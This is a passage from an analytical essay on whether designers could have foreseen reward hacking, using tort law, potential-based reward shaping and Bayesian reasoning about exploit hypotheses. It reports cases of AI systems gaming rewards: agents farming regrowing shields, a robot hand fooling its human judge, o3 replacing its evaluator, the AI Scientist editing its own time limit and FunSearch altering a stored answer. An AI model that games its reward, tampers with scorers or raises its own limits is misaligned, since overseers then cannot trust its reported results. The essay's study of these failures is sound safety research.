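Courts and reviewers also consider foresight for different purposes. A court asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, in order to decide who pays. A reviewer who reads a designer's notes asks what she actually foresaw, in order to decide how much credit she deserves. A broad description of the harm helped the burned boy hold the Post Office liable, but in a review it would count a sentence anyone could have written as a successful prediction. Lord Pearce's concern for fairness to an injured child is no reason to be generous to a designer who claims credit. We can consistently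 hold developers responsible for a type of harm they could have guarded against and still deny that a vague warning of it was an impressive forecast.

Scholars of AI liability have run into the same problem. Ryan Calo, in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), worries that robots' "emergent" behavior, meaning useful behavior that nobody programmed in advance, could injure people without anyone having intended or foreseen it. Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), adds that if courts treat what a learning system does as unforeseeable, its victims may be unable to claim compensation from anyone. But he also points out that designers often build such systems to find solutions people would not have thought of, so they intend the system to do something unforeseen, even if they do not intend the particular act.

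Scherer's observation describes the same event at two levels of detail. Every designer of a learning agent expects it to do something she hasn't thought of. If that were enough for foreseeability, she would be responsible for whatever the agent did, however careful she had been. But she would hardly ever be responsible for anything if she had to have been able to name the particular act. A court that wants a result between these extremes has to describe the event more specifically than "something unexpected" but less specifically than the exact act, as the judges did with the lamp and the cyanide bath.

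### Naming enough to prevent it

The trial judge in Doughty had found the factory liable based on a general warning. He reasoned that it was common knowledge that some substances explode at such temperatures, so the factory should have taken every possible precaution to keep anything that could explode out of the bath. Lord Justice Diplock objected that the furnace was meant for putting things into. Under the judge's rule, the factory would have been liable for any explosion, however carefully it had checked beforehand that an object was safe.

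The warning that "some substances explode" fails the remedy standard for a similar reason. It doesn't identify what to keep away from the bath, so the only reliable precaution would have been to stop using the furnace. The warning that "asbestos cement releases water above 500 degrees" would have met the standard, because the factory could have bought different covers. The manager would not have needed to predict who would knock a cover into the bath or how far the liquid would fly.

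An exploit from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles for testing teams of learning agents, has the same structure. Its designers wanted to reward progress during a battle, so they rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemies, called Protoss, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to destroy Protoss units and instead repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

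The mechanism is that damage can earn points, disappear, and then earn points again. A designer who knew that shields regrow could have rewarded only lasting damage or subtracted points whenever a shield recovered. She would not have needed to predict which enemy the agents would spare or what they would do while its shield recovered. If she had known only the exploit category, that intermediate steps may earn more points than winning, she would have suspected the damage reward without knowing what was wrong with it.

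### A reward that loops cannot farm

Reward loops are much older than the StarCraft agents. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discuss two early cases in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). In one, researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. In the other, a simulated soccer player received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible.

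In each of these cases, the agent returns to much the same situation with more points than before. A designer can prevent this with a bonus that adds up to zero around every loop, and we can work out what form such a bonus must take.

Let F(s, s′) be the bonus for moving from state s to state s′, where a state is everything about the situation that matters at one moment. Take two different routes from state A to state B, and one way back from B to A. Each route together with the way back makes a loop, so each round trip has a total bonus of zero. The way back is the same in both, so the two outward routes must have equal totals. The total bonus for reaching a state therefore doesn't depend on the route. The designer can give each state a number Φ(s), equal to the total bonus for getting there from a fixed starting point. The bonus for a single move is then the difference between two of these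 numbers:

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell call Φ a potential. Height is a familiar example, since a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended.

Most reinforcement learning programs also discount the future. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. Ng, Harada and Russell therefore use a slightly different formula:

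F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over n steps, an agent that starts in state s₀ collects this discounted total:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel, because +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks toward zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every strategy gets the same total bonus, so the best strategy without the bonus is still best with it.

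The shield of a single Protoss unit makes a simple test. Suppose it has 40 points, and let the potential be the amount of shield currently missing. The potential is then 0 when the shield is full and 40 when it is gone. With no discounting (γ = 1), one cycle looks like this:

| Step | Shield afterward | Original reward | Potential afterward | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents shoot the shield down | 0 | +40 | 40 | 40 − 0 = +40 |
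| The agents wait and it regrows | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 40 = −40 |
| Total for the cycle | | +40 | | 0 |

After ten cycles, the agents have earned 400 points under the original reward and none under the potential form. They still receive 40 points when they break the shield, so the bonus still guides them toward attacking. The total is also zero with discounting. If γ = 0.9 and each stage takes one step, the attack earns 0.9 × 40 = 36 points, and the regrowth subtracts 40 points one step later, which discounts to 0.9 × 40 = 36.

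### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a potential-based bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged, even if that strategy is an exploit. In CoastRunners, where the reward was the game's own score, such a bonus for progress along the course would have left circling as attractive as before. To remove the exploit, a designer would have had to replace the score, for example with a reward for finishing, and then convert the points for hitting targets into a potential-based bonus.

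The StarCraft agents also exploited the environment when they had no damage bonus to collect. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the researchers used no shaping rewards in the first experiments, and that the agents in those experiments left the fighting to the game's built-in AI. Changing the shape of a damage bonus would not have stopped them.

When a battle ends, the cancellation leaves a remainder. Without discounting, the total bonus is the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so agents that leave the shield down at the end keep their 40 points. They can collect them only once, but this might still change which of two strategies scores higher. The usual solution is to set the potential to zero in every final state, which removes the remainder.

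Some bonuses also depend on more than the current state. Whidden, another contributor to the collection by Dharna and colleagues, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen. The agent stopped exploring and stayed where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. The reward for a screen depended on which earlier screens the program had stored, so a potential defined only on the game's current state could not represent it. Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. To choose that fix, he had to find out that the animations were triggering the reward.

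The theorem also applies only to the best possible strategies. Real training often stops at a worse one, and a potential-based bonus could still affect which one the agent learns.

### The wrong reason for the right precaution

The boat accident in Sutton is a difficult case for the remedy standard. ScotWays notes that the council accepted it should have removed the boat because children might fall through the rotten deck. The description "children may fall through the deck" was therefore detailed enough to identify a precaution that would also have prevented the accident with the jack. Taken literally, the remedy standard implies that anyone who foresaw a child falling through the deck also foresaw the boat toppling off a jack.

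The same thing could happen in hide-and-seek, where a designer might wall in the arena to save computing time and so stop hiders from running away forever, without having thought of that exploit. The standard should therefore also require that the description cover the behavior itself and that the precaution work for the reason the description gives. The worry about the deck then fails, because the jack would have been just as dangerous under a boat with sound planks. The warning that targets can give points more than once passes, because giving points for each target only once stops the circling for that reason.

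Conversely, a designer might predict an exploit in full but have no affordable way to stop it. For example, she might predict box surfing exactly but be unable to change how the simulator moves its agents. She would still have foreseen the surfing, even though she lacked the budget for a repair. The standard should therefore be whether her description was detailed enough to show what would have to change, even if she couldn't make the change.

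Whether someone ought to act on a vague warning does depend partly on the burden of acting. The owners of ships damaged in the Wagon Mound fire brought a separate case. According to Justia's *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the trial court found that reasonable officers would have regarded a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. In 1966 the Privy Council found for the shipowners, partly because discharging the oil served no useful purpose, so avoiding even a small risk would have cost nothing. The House of Lords took a similar view of the derelict boat. The summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* states that foreseeability "does not denote a fixed point on the scale of probability". Likewise, a designer who can make each target give its reward only once, with no drawback, has little excuse for waiting until she can predict the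 lagoon exploit.

How much detail the remedy standard requires also depends on which remedies exist. Repairing the StarCraft reward directly required knowing that shields regrow. But Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse to their theorem, which says that any bonus for moving between states that lacks the potential form will lead the agent away from the best strategy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how a game works can therefore still choose a safe form for her bonuses. If she does so routinely, she needs to know only the exploit category to protect herself from reward loops. No comparable formula exists for box surfing, so she would still have to discover that agents can push themselves along while off the ground.

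## What had been written down before each behavior appeared

After an exploit comes to light, designers may remember having half expected it, and reviewers can usually find an old warning that fits. Relying on dated documents reduces this hindsight bias. A warning should count only if somebody published it before the system ran, and it should get credit only for the level of specificity it had when published. To reach the mechanism level, a warning must name a feature that a designer could look for in her own system. "None found" means that no such warning turned up, though an older document may contain one.

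### Six sources of reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues) appeared in June 2016, six months before OpenAI described the circling boat. Reward hacking is one of its five research problems, and many of its examples involve an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Amodei and colleagues list six ways reward hacking can arise.

| Source of reward hacking | Example | Does it fit the boat? |
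|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | A robot that gets reward for seeing no messes closes its eyes | No. The game counts every hit correctly |
| Complicated systems | An agent can in principle run any code it likes from inside Super Mario | Only loosely. It fits every complicated game |
| Abstract rewards | A learned reward function gives absurdly high values to some inputs | No. Nobody trained a model to produce the score |
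| Goodhart's law | A robot that gets reward for using cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain | Yes |
| Feedback loops | Popular ads appear in larger type, which makes them more popular | No. Hitting a target doesn't make the next hit worth more |
| Environmental embedding | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts the score | No. The boat leaves the scoring alone |

Goodhart's law, an idea from economics, is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In CoastRunners, people who are trying to race earn points as they progress, but an agent that tried only to collect points did so without progressing through the race. Goodhart's law warned of this failure at the category level. A generous reader could easily count the entry on feedback loops as a second successful prediction, since the boat does go round in a loop, but that entry is about rewards that amplify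 themselves.

Another example is closer to the boat's behavior. If a robot is rewarded for cleaning up messes, Amodei and colleagues write, it "may intentionally create work". Both the robot and the boat can keep earning reward because the reward counts events that can happen again. But the robot makes its own messes, while the game replaces the boat's targets automatically. A designer who had read about the robot might have asked only whether the boat could make new targets, correctly concluded that it couldn't, and missed the exploit.

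Ng, Harada and Russell gave a narrower warning much earlier, in 1999. They described the circling bicycle and explained that such loops are rewarding because the agent can return to where it started with more points than before. They didn't mention reappearing targets, but a designer could check any game for loops of this kind, so their warning reaches the mechanism level.

### An author of the list

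OpenAI published its post about the boat on December 21, 2016. Dario Amodei, one of its two authors, was also the first author of the June paper, and the post refers readers to that paper for a longer discussion. At least one of the post's authors had therefore published the right category six months earlier, yet the team still assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. It is unclear from the post who chose the game or whether Amodei looked at its scoring rule beforehand. He may have checked the game against his list and missed the problem.

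It is also uncertain whether the warning came first. Clark and Amodei don't say when the agent was trained, only that OpenAI had "recently started using Universe", its software for training and measuring agents, for new experiments. The training therefore probably took place between June and December. Amodei might already have known about the boat in June, since Dharna and colleagues cite both the paper and the post for the anecdote. But the paper's discussion of reward hacking doesn't mention the game, and Amodei and his coauthors would have had less need for a hypothetical robot if they had known of a real example.

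Amodei and colleagues argued that cases which look unrelated have general causes, and that researchers could find defenses against those causes. They were not trying to forecast particular exploits. One defense they suggest is a cap on reward. If the designers of the boat experiment had capped the total at the most that a finished race can earn, circling the lagoon would no longer have earned more reward than finishing, although the agent could still have circled until it reached the cap. The designers could have set this cap knowing only the category of exploit, but they would first have needed a reason to distrust the score. Expectations at the time were modest, and the announcement by Google (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today". But Amodei and colleagues did write that agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games.

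In 2017, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, encountered a different entry on the list while working on an OpenAI team that trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one in each pair that looked closer to success. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

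The 2016 entry on partially observed goals covers this behavior, because the reward depended on what the judge could see. But it doesn't identify depth as the missing information. The team needed to know that before it could add visual cues to help people judge distance, so the entry gets credit only for predicting the general category.

### Flowers and the noisy TV

Peter Whidden's Pokémon agent was rewarded for new screens. It seemed to do well at first because it soon left the starting room and went outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, watching the animated water and flowers.

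Researchers already had a name for this, the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for novelty can become stuck in front of anything that keeps changing unpredictably, such as a television showing static. Dharna and colleagues credit it to a 2017 paper by Fortunato and colleagues. That is the earliest date found, but the origin remains uncertain because they don't quote the passage. If the date is right, the warning was in print about seven years before the 2024 project they cite for Whidden's agent.

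The warning reaches the mechanism level because it names both the reward for novelty and an endless source of novelty. A designer who knew of the warning could have opened the game, looked for anything that moves by itself, and measured whether the movement was enough to earn a reward. She still couldn't have predicted which corner of the town the agent would choose. Dharna and colleagues add a third condition, that the agent worked from raw pixels. If its input had shown only that flowers were present, the changing shapes of their petals wouldn't have mattered. They suspect, though, that such an agent might find another source of novelty in the information it did receive.

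Whidden's account doesn't mention the noisy TV. Dharna and colleagues make the connection, so he may never have heard of the problem. Or he may have known about it and believed his novelty threshold was high enough to ignore small animations, in which case he foresaw the mechanism but misjudged the threshold.

### Leaving the fight to another program

No comparable warning turned up for the StarCraft agents that left the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI took command of any units outside that area. Amodei and colleagues had written in 2016 that agents exploit bugs in their environments, which covers the general category but not this mechanism.

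The weakness was in the connection between two programs. The researchers' software commanded units inside a certain area, and StarCraft had its own way of handling units that nobody was commanding. An expert on only one program would have had little reason to think about what happened when control passed between them. The people who connected the programs, including Jakob Foerster, were best placed to foresee the problem, but the rising rewards had reassured them. Dharna and colleagues point out that walking out of the area was far easier to learn than coordinating several soldiers in battle.

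In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported that an evolved circuit, which was supposed to generate a steady signal, had instead become a radio that picked up waves from nearby computers. As with the StarCraft agents, something outside the learning system did the work. Amodei and colleagues retold the story in 2016 as an example of an unexpected solution that was formally correct. They didn't warn that an agent might find another system to do its job. If we gave them credit for that warning, we would be choosing our description of the radio case with the StarCraft agents already in mind.

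The same benchmark also produced the shield exploit, and it is unclear which behavior came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the area after the researchers had fixed the shield reward, but Foerster says they left during the first experiments, before that reward existed. Whichever came first would have been a recent reminder to look for other exploits. The order makes no difference under a rule about publication, because Dharna and colleagues list both accounts as new in 2026.

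### A walker that hardly used its feet

Sumeet Batra and colleagues had a definite expectation that turned out to be wrong. They were working with a standard task in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. The usual version ends an attempt when the torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. They removed this limit to see what would happen.

Their algorithm looked for many different ways of moving instead of a single best one. It distinguished them by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that they had thought 0 was unreachable. Without the height limit, the robot immediately fell over and used its hips to push itself along, with its torso and hands in the air and both values near 0.

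It is doubtful that this was specification gaming. The researchers wanted the algorithm to explore the whole range of foot contact, and it reached an end of that range that they had thought impossible. But their mistake is relevant to foresight, because a designer who believes that a robot can't move without foot contact has no reason to guard against its doing so.

Two earlier cases could have corrected that belief. In work that Cully and colleagues published in 2015, a similar algorithm found that a six-legged robot could turn upside down and travel quickly without its feet touching the ground. Joel Lehman and colleagues included the story in their 2020 collection of surprises from evolutionary computation. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues described the humanoid that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. So by the time Batra and colleagues published their work in 2024,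 it was already in print that a simulated body can travel on parts other than its feet. I found no earlier account of a humanoid gliding on its hips.

### What the hide-and-seek team expected of its simulator

In a blog post about the finished experiment, the hide-and-seek researchers wrote that agents quite commonly "find a way to exploit the environment you build or the physics engine". The remark could pass for a forecast of box surfing, but it doesn't count as a prior warning because it came after the experiment.

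The words "quite often" in the same sentence suggest that the researchers had seen such exploits elsewhere and may have expected more. However, they reportedly predicted chasing, hiding and forts, and no earlier statement from them about the physics engine turned up. As with StarCraft, the wider literature had described the category by June 2016. No earlier description turned up of the mechanism, which was that agents could push themselves along while off the ground.

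Whoever on the team set up the agents' movement presumably knew how it worked. But a person could know that a force acts in midair without realizing that an agent could stand on a box, hold it and ride. A list of the simulator's features might have mentioned the midair force without anyone recognizing it as a weakness.

### A scorer within reach

Of these behaviors, o3's replacement of its evaluator has the clearest precedent in the 2016 list. Under "environmental embedding", Amodei and colleagues explain that a reward "must be computed somewhere", such as in a sensor or a set of transistors, so an agent with a wide enough range of actions could change whatever computes it. They were writing about future systems, but they described a feature that a designer can check, namely whether the agent can reach the scorer. They get credit for describing the mechanism nine years before METR published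 its tests of o3.

In a related incident from 2024, the AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, reached a two-hour time limit and edited its code to raise the limit to four hours. This was a weaker warning about evaluators because the system changed a restriction on its work instead of a score. A closer match comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier. That probably happened before METR tested o3, but no account of it from before 2026 turned up, so METR's researchers could not be expected to have read about it.

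### Case against level

The seven cases reach different levels. The years in the first column are those in which the behavior or the associated work was published.

| Case | Narrowest level found | Earliest warning found at that level | Anything narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circles a lagoon (2016) | Mechanism | Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999: an agent can collect a reward again by going round a loop | None found |
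| Robot hand fools its judge (2017) | Category | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016: partially observed goals | None found |
| StarCraft agents leave the controlled area (2019) | Category | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016: bugs in environments | None found |
| Seeker surfs on a box (2019) | Category | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016: bugs in environments | None found |
| Pokémon agent watches flowers (2024) | Mechanism | Fortunato and colleagues, 2017, according to Dharna and colleagues: the noisy TV | None found |
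| Humanoid travels on its hips (2024) | Mechanism | Cully and colleagues, 2015, as later retold: a robot moves without using its feet | None found |
| o3 replaces its evaluator (2025) | Mechanism | Amodei and colleagues, June 2016: an agent can tamper with whatever counts the score | None found |

Every case had a published warning at least at the category level, but none had one that named the specific behavior. In four cases, the warning reached the mechanism level, and the mechanism involved a feature that many systems share. Any game can let a player collect the same reward twice, and any computer can leave the scorer within reach of the program being scored. The other three cases depended on how particular people had set up a camera, a control area or a way of moving. Someone who had never worked with that setup could hardly have written a mechanism-level warning.

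Seven cases is a small sample, and the result depends on how broadly a mechanism may be worded. A stricter reader could require a warning to mention a feature of the game itself, such as reappearing targets or animated flowers. All four mechanism-level warnings would then count only at the category level. A longer search, however, could only make the dates earlier or the levels more specific.

### Collections of surprises

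The larger problem is how Dharna et al. collected the cases. They asked colleagues for stories in which AI "surprised its creators", gave a sample story to show the "surprise factor" they wanted, and chose 26. A case had to have surprised its designers to be included, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often designers are surprised.

Exploits that somebody foresaw and prevented leave no anecdote. Suppose one laboratory's environments contain 100 loopholes. Its designers foresee and close 70, and agents find the other 30. A second laboratory's environments contain only 30 loopholes. Its designers foresee none, and agents find them all. Each laboratory produces 30 surprising stories, so a reader couldn't tell from the stories which laboratory's designers had foreseen most of their loopholes.

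Loopholes that no agent has found yet are missing too. In one task based on NetHack, an agent has to reach a character called the Oracle. One agent instead ate a yellow mold that made it hallucinate, so that monsters kept changing their appearance. When a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success. Before an agent found this trick, which earlier algorithms had not, a warning that the reward function could count a hallucinated Oracle as the real one would have seemed like a false alarm. Working backward from exploits to warnings also leaves out real false alarms, so it can't show what share of warnings come true.

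Another difficulty is that some accounts rely on memory. Sixteen of the 26 anecdotes were new to the collection, including those about the flowers, the walker, and the StarCraft agents that left the fight. The StarCraft benchmark dates from 2019, so its designers were recalling their expectations years later, for editors who had asked for surprises. The boat is better evidence on this point because OpenAI admitted its mistaken assumption in a post that apparently came soon after the experiment.

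Designers can also know things they never publish. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss fusion laboratory reported on a learned controller for the magnets in an experimental reactor. The controller steadied the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy strain on the machine. The Swiss engineers were surprised that this worked, but they would never have done it themselves because they already knew it was a bad idea. A result of "none found" in a search of publications doesn't rule out that kind of knowledge.

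The result least affected by these problems is that a published warning at the mechanism level doesn't guarantee that the next designer will expect the behavior. The account of the upside-down robot was in print before Batra and colleagues published their walker, yet they recall thinking that a robot couldn't move without its feet. Selection for surprise can distort how often designers fail to foresee an exploit, but it can't change what was already in print. A collection of surprises can't show how often such a warning reaches a designer in time, because a designer who had received it would have had no surprise to report.

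## What a broad hypothesis predicts and what it leaves open

A category that a designer listed before training can later serve as a hypothesis about what the system learned. The broadest such hypothesis is "it will use some exploit". A particular behavior can count for or against it, even though the hypothesis doesn't mention details like hooked legs or a burning boat. We can treat the hypothesis as a union of specific ones, one for each exploit the system might use, and work out how strongly the union predicts that behavior.

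Let H be the broad hypothesis, let H₁, H₂ and so on be the specific hypotheses it contains, and let E be the behavior the designer sees. If the specific hypotheses don't overlap, then:

P(E|H) = Σ P(Hᵢ|H) · P(E|Hᵢ)

P(E|H) is the probability of the behavior if the broad hypothesis H is true, which statisticians call the likelihood of H. P(Hᵢ|H) is the probability of one specific hypothesis if H is true, and these probabilities add up to 1. The likelihood of H is therefore a weighted average of the specific hypotheses' likelihoods, with the P(Hᵢ|H) as weights. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) call these weights "sub-priors" in *New theory about old evidence*.

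### A hundred possible exploits

Suppose an environment contains 100 possible exploits and the designer considers them equally likely, so each has a weight of 0.01. A system that has learned exploit 7 uses it with probability 0.9 and never uses any of the other 99. A system that has learned the intended goal uses any given exploit by accident with probability 0.0001. The designer runs the system once and sees exploit 7.

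Only one of the hundred specific hypotheses predicts this, so the sum has a single term, 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009.

| Hypothesis | Probability of seeing exploit 7 |
|---|---|
| The system has learned exploit 7 | 0.9 |
| The system has learned some exploit | 0.009 |
| The system has learned the intended goal | 0.0001 |

The behavior is 90 times as probable under the broad hypothesis as under the intended goal, so observing it multiplies the odds of an exploit by 90. How sure the designer should then be also depends on the odds she started with. If she had thought the intended goal nine times as likely as an exploit, the odds are now 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, that the system has learned an exploit. Exploit 7 had less than a 1% chance under the broad hypothesis, but observing it still strongly supports that hypothesis because the behavior was far less likely under the intended goal.

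The behavior is 100 times as probable under the specific hypothesis as under the broad one. Before the run, the specific hypothesis was a hundredth as probable as the broad one, so observing the behavior makes the two equally probable. The specific hypothesis can't become the more probable of the two, because the broad one contains it. The designer has learned which exploit it is, which amounts to about 6.6 bits of information.

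Only someone who named exploit 7 in advance can claim credit for the 100 to 1 ratio. For example, if I draw the queen of hearts from a shuffled deck, the hypothesis that every card is the queen of hearts predicts that draw 52 times as well as the hypothesis that the deck is ordinary, but nobody should believe it on that basis.

If the designer had recorded only that the system used some exploit, without noting which, her evidence for the broad hypothesis would have been just as strong. Some exploit occurs with probability 0.9 under the broad hypothesis and 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 under the intended goal, again a ratio of 90 to 1. Knowing that it was exploit 7 doesn't help her decide whether the system exploits at all. This is only true because, under each hypothesis, all 100 exploits are equally likely. If well-behaved systems often used exploit 7 by accident, she would need to know that it was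 the one she saw.

The result also depends on the weights. With a weight of 0.0001 for exploit 7, the likelihood of the broad hypothesis would have been 0.00009, and the same run would have slightly favored the intended goal. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out in 1990 that even if evidence is certain under one hypothesis, we can't tell from that alone how probable the evidence is under an either-or claim that includes the hypothesis. Two designers who both predict "some exploit" but weight the exploits differently can therefore disagree about what one run shows.

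Repeated runs soon settle that disagreement. If exploit 7 appears in two independent runs, the odds favor the broad hypothesis by 810,000 to 1 with the original weight and by 8,100 to 1 with the tiny one.

### One of many habits, or one disposition

So far, "it exploits" has meant that the system has one of a hundred separate habits and the designer doesn't know which. It could also mean that the system has a single disposition to take whatever exploit is available. A system with that disposition could itself use any of the hundred exploits, whereas under the first reading the habit is fixed and the designer just doesn't know what it is.

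One run can't distinguish a single disposition from a union of habits. If a system with the single disposition uses one of 100 exploits with probability 0.9, and each is equally likely, it uses exploit 7 with probability 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.009, the same as under the union of habits.

The habit and the disposition lead to different behavior when the designer patches exploit 7 and runs the system again without further training. A system with the habit repeats the same actions, which no longer work, and has a probability of about 0.01 of finding one of the other 99 exploits by accident. If the system has the disposition, it switches to another exploit.

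| What happens after the patch | Probability if it has habit 7 | Probability if it has the single disposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses another exploit | 0.0099 | 0.9 | Favors the disposition by about 91 to 1 |
| It uses no exploit | 0.9901 | 0.1 | Favors the habit by about 10 to 1 |

The same is true of a new environment that shares none of the hundred exploits. The hypothesis of separate habits gives no reason to expect exploits there, while the hypothesis of a single disposition does. A designer who saw the boat circle and concluded "it exploits" would have had reason to expect exploits in another game only if she meant that the agent had this general disposition, and she could not have learned that from the circling alone.

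The figures for the single disposition assume that the system is good at finding exploits. A system disposed to take any exploit it finds might still do nothing wrong after the patch, simply because it failed to notice the other 99 loopholes. The 10 to 1 ratio in favor of the habit is therefore too high for a system that may be bad at finding exploits.

Further training causes the opposite error. If the designer patches exploit 7 and resumes training on the same flawed proxy, training may replace habit 7 with habit 12. The new exploit shows that the proxy is still flawed, but it is poor evidence of a general disposition to look for loopholes. The hide-and-seek seekers began box surfing after the hiders had locked the ramps, but the agents kept training for hundreds of millions of episodes, so the new exploit doesn't show that the seekers had such a disposition. A fairer test would be to keep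 one type of exploit out of training and then check whether the system uses it.

A disposition can also be of intermediate breadth. For example, a system might tamper with any grader it can reach but never look for simulator bugs. This hypothesis predicts exploits in new environments only where the system can reach the grader. o3 gamed several different tasks, which counts against a habit tied to one of them but doesn't show whether the model would use any exploit or only certain kinds.

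### Something not on the list

The example assumed a complete list of 100 exploits, which no real designer has. A designer can complete her list by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", but it is unclear how probable exploit 7, or anything else, would be if the catch-all were true.

Statisticians argued about what a broad hypothesis predicts in a discussion published in 1962, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage replied that one can always add "something else" to the end of the list. Barnard answered that we don't know the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Savage had already conceded that such probabilities are vague, but he thought this would matter little because "something else" was usually very improbable. When Dennis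 Lindley suggested calling the probability of "something else" ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, Barnard pointed out that ε "may be anything up to 1".

The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, was less confident than Savage in existing lists of hypotheses. According to Salmon, Shimony thought scientists know from experience that research is difficult, so they should give fairly low probabilities to the hypotheses they have and a fairly high one to the catch-all. Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a specific number.

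Salmon considered the likelihood of the catch-all an even worse problem than its prior probability. The catch-all is the union of all the hypotheses that nobody takes seriously, including those nobody has thought of. Some would make the evidence certain and others impossible, and we can't average over them because we don't know their predictions or their weights. He compared estimating the likelihood to guessing the future history of science.

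The gap can change the answer completely. Suppose the designer gives the catch-all a 10 percent probability before the run and splits the other 90 percent equally between the intended goal and the hundred listed exploits. Let x be the unknown probability of the observed behavior under the catch-all.

| If x is | Some listed exploit | Intended goal | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
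| 0.009 | 81.1% | 0.9% | 18.0% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 0.05% | 95.6% |

The designer may be almost sure that the system has learned a listed exploit, or almost sure that it hasn't, depending on a number she has no way to find. In every row, however, a listed exploit is 90 times as probable as the intended goal. Salmon recommended comparing named hypotheses with each other because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio. But as Barnard remarked in the 1962 discussion, a ratio gives the odds for one hypothesis against another, not against "the rest of the universe".

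Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the danger of leaving out a hypothesis with a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1 percent of dishes to be infected in a careful kitchen and 20 percent in a careless one. All five tests come back positive. This is over three million times as probable in a careless kitchen as in a careful one, so if those are the only two possibilities, she should be nearly certain that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated. That would make five positives certain, which is 3,125 times their probability in a careless kitchen. A designer who sees a high score and asks only whether her agent has learned the task well or badly similarly leaves out the possibility that the score no longer measures the task.

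Five positives were very improbable under both of the inspector's original hypotheses, which could have made her suspicious of her list. Salmon gives a real example from physics. In 1831 David Brewster pointed out that light passing through certain gases loses very narrow bands of color, leaving dark lines in the spectrum. Neither the wave theory nor the particle theory could explain these lines. Salmon writes that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong at this point", and the lines later helped to overthrow classical physics.

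Besides a low probability, Wenmackers and Romeijn require that some other result was much more probable. Any exact sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of only 1 in 1,024, but no other sequence is more probable. The inspector, by contrast, could have expected mostly negative tests.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose leaving the prior and the likelihood of the catch-all undefined. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, she removes it from the catch-all, gives it a prior retroactively, and checks it against the evidence she already has. John Earman, who called this "shaving off", worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares of the probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that an undefined quantity can't run out. However, according to *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, their method loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian who keeps collecting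 data will come to agree with the true hypothesis. For example, a designer who adds a new goal hypothesis after every odd run, each made to fit the runs so far, may never settle on one.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disputes that the catch-all is defective, using the example of someone who receives a wrapped book and has only ever heard of novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect some other kind of book, even without knowing what kind. Likewise, if half the exploits in a laboratory's earlier projects were missing from its lists, its designers have a reasonable basis for a prior probability of "an exploit not on this list". This is a good reply to the claim that no such probability can have a basis. But no one can work out from that record how probable box surfing is if the exploit is an unlisted one, and Barnard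 raised the same kind of question about the penny.

### Is a listed glitch unconceived?

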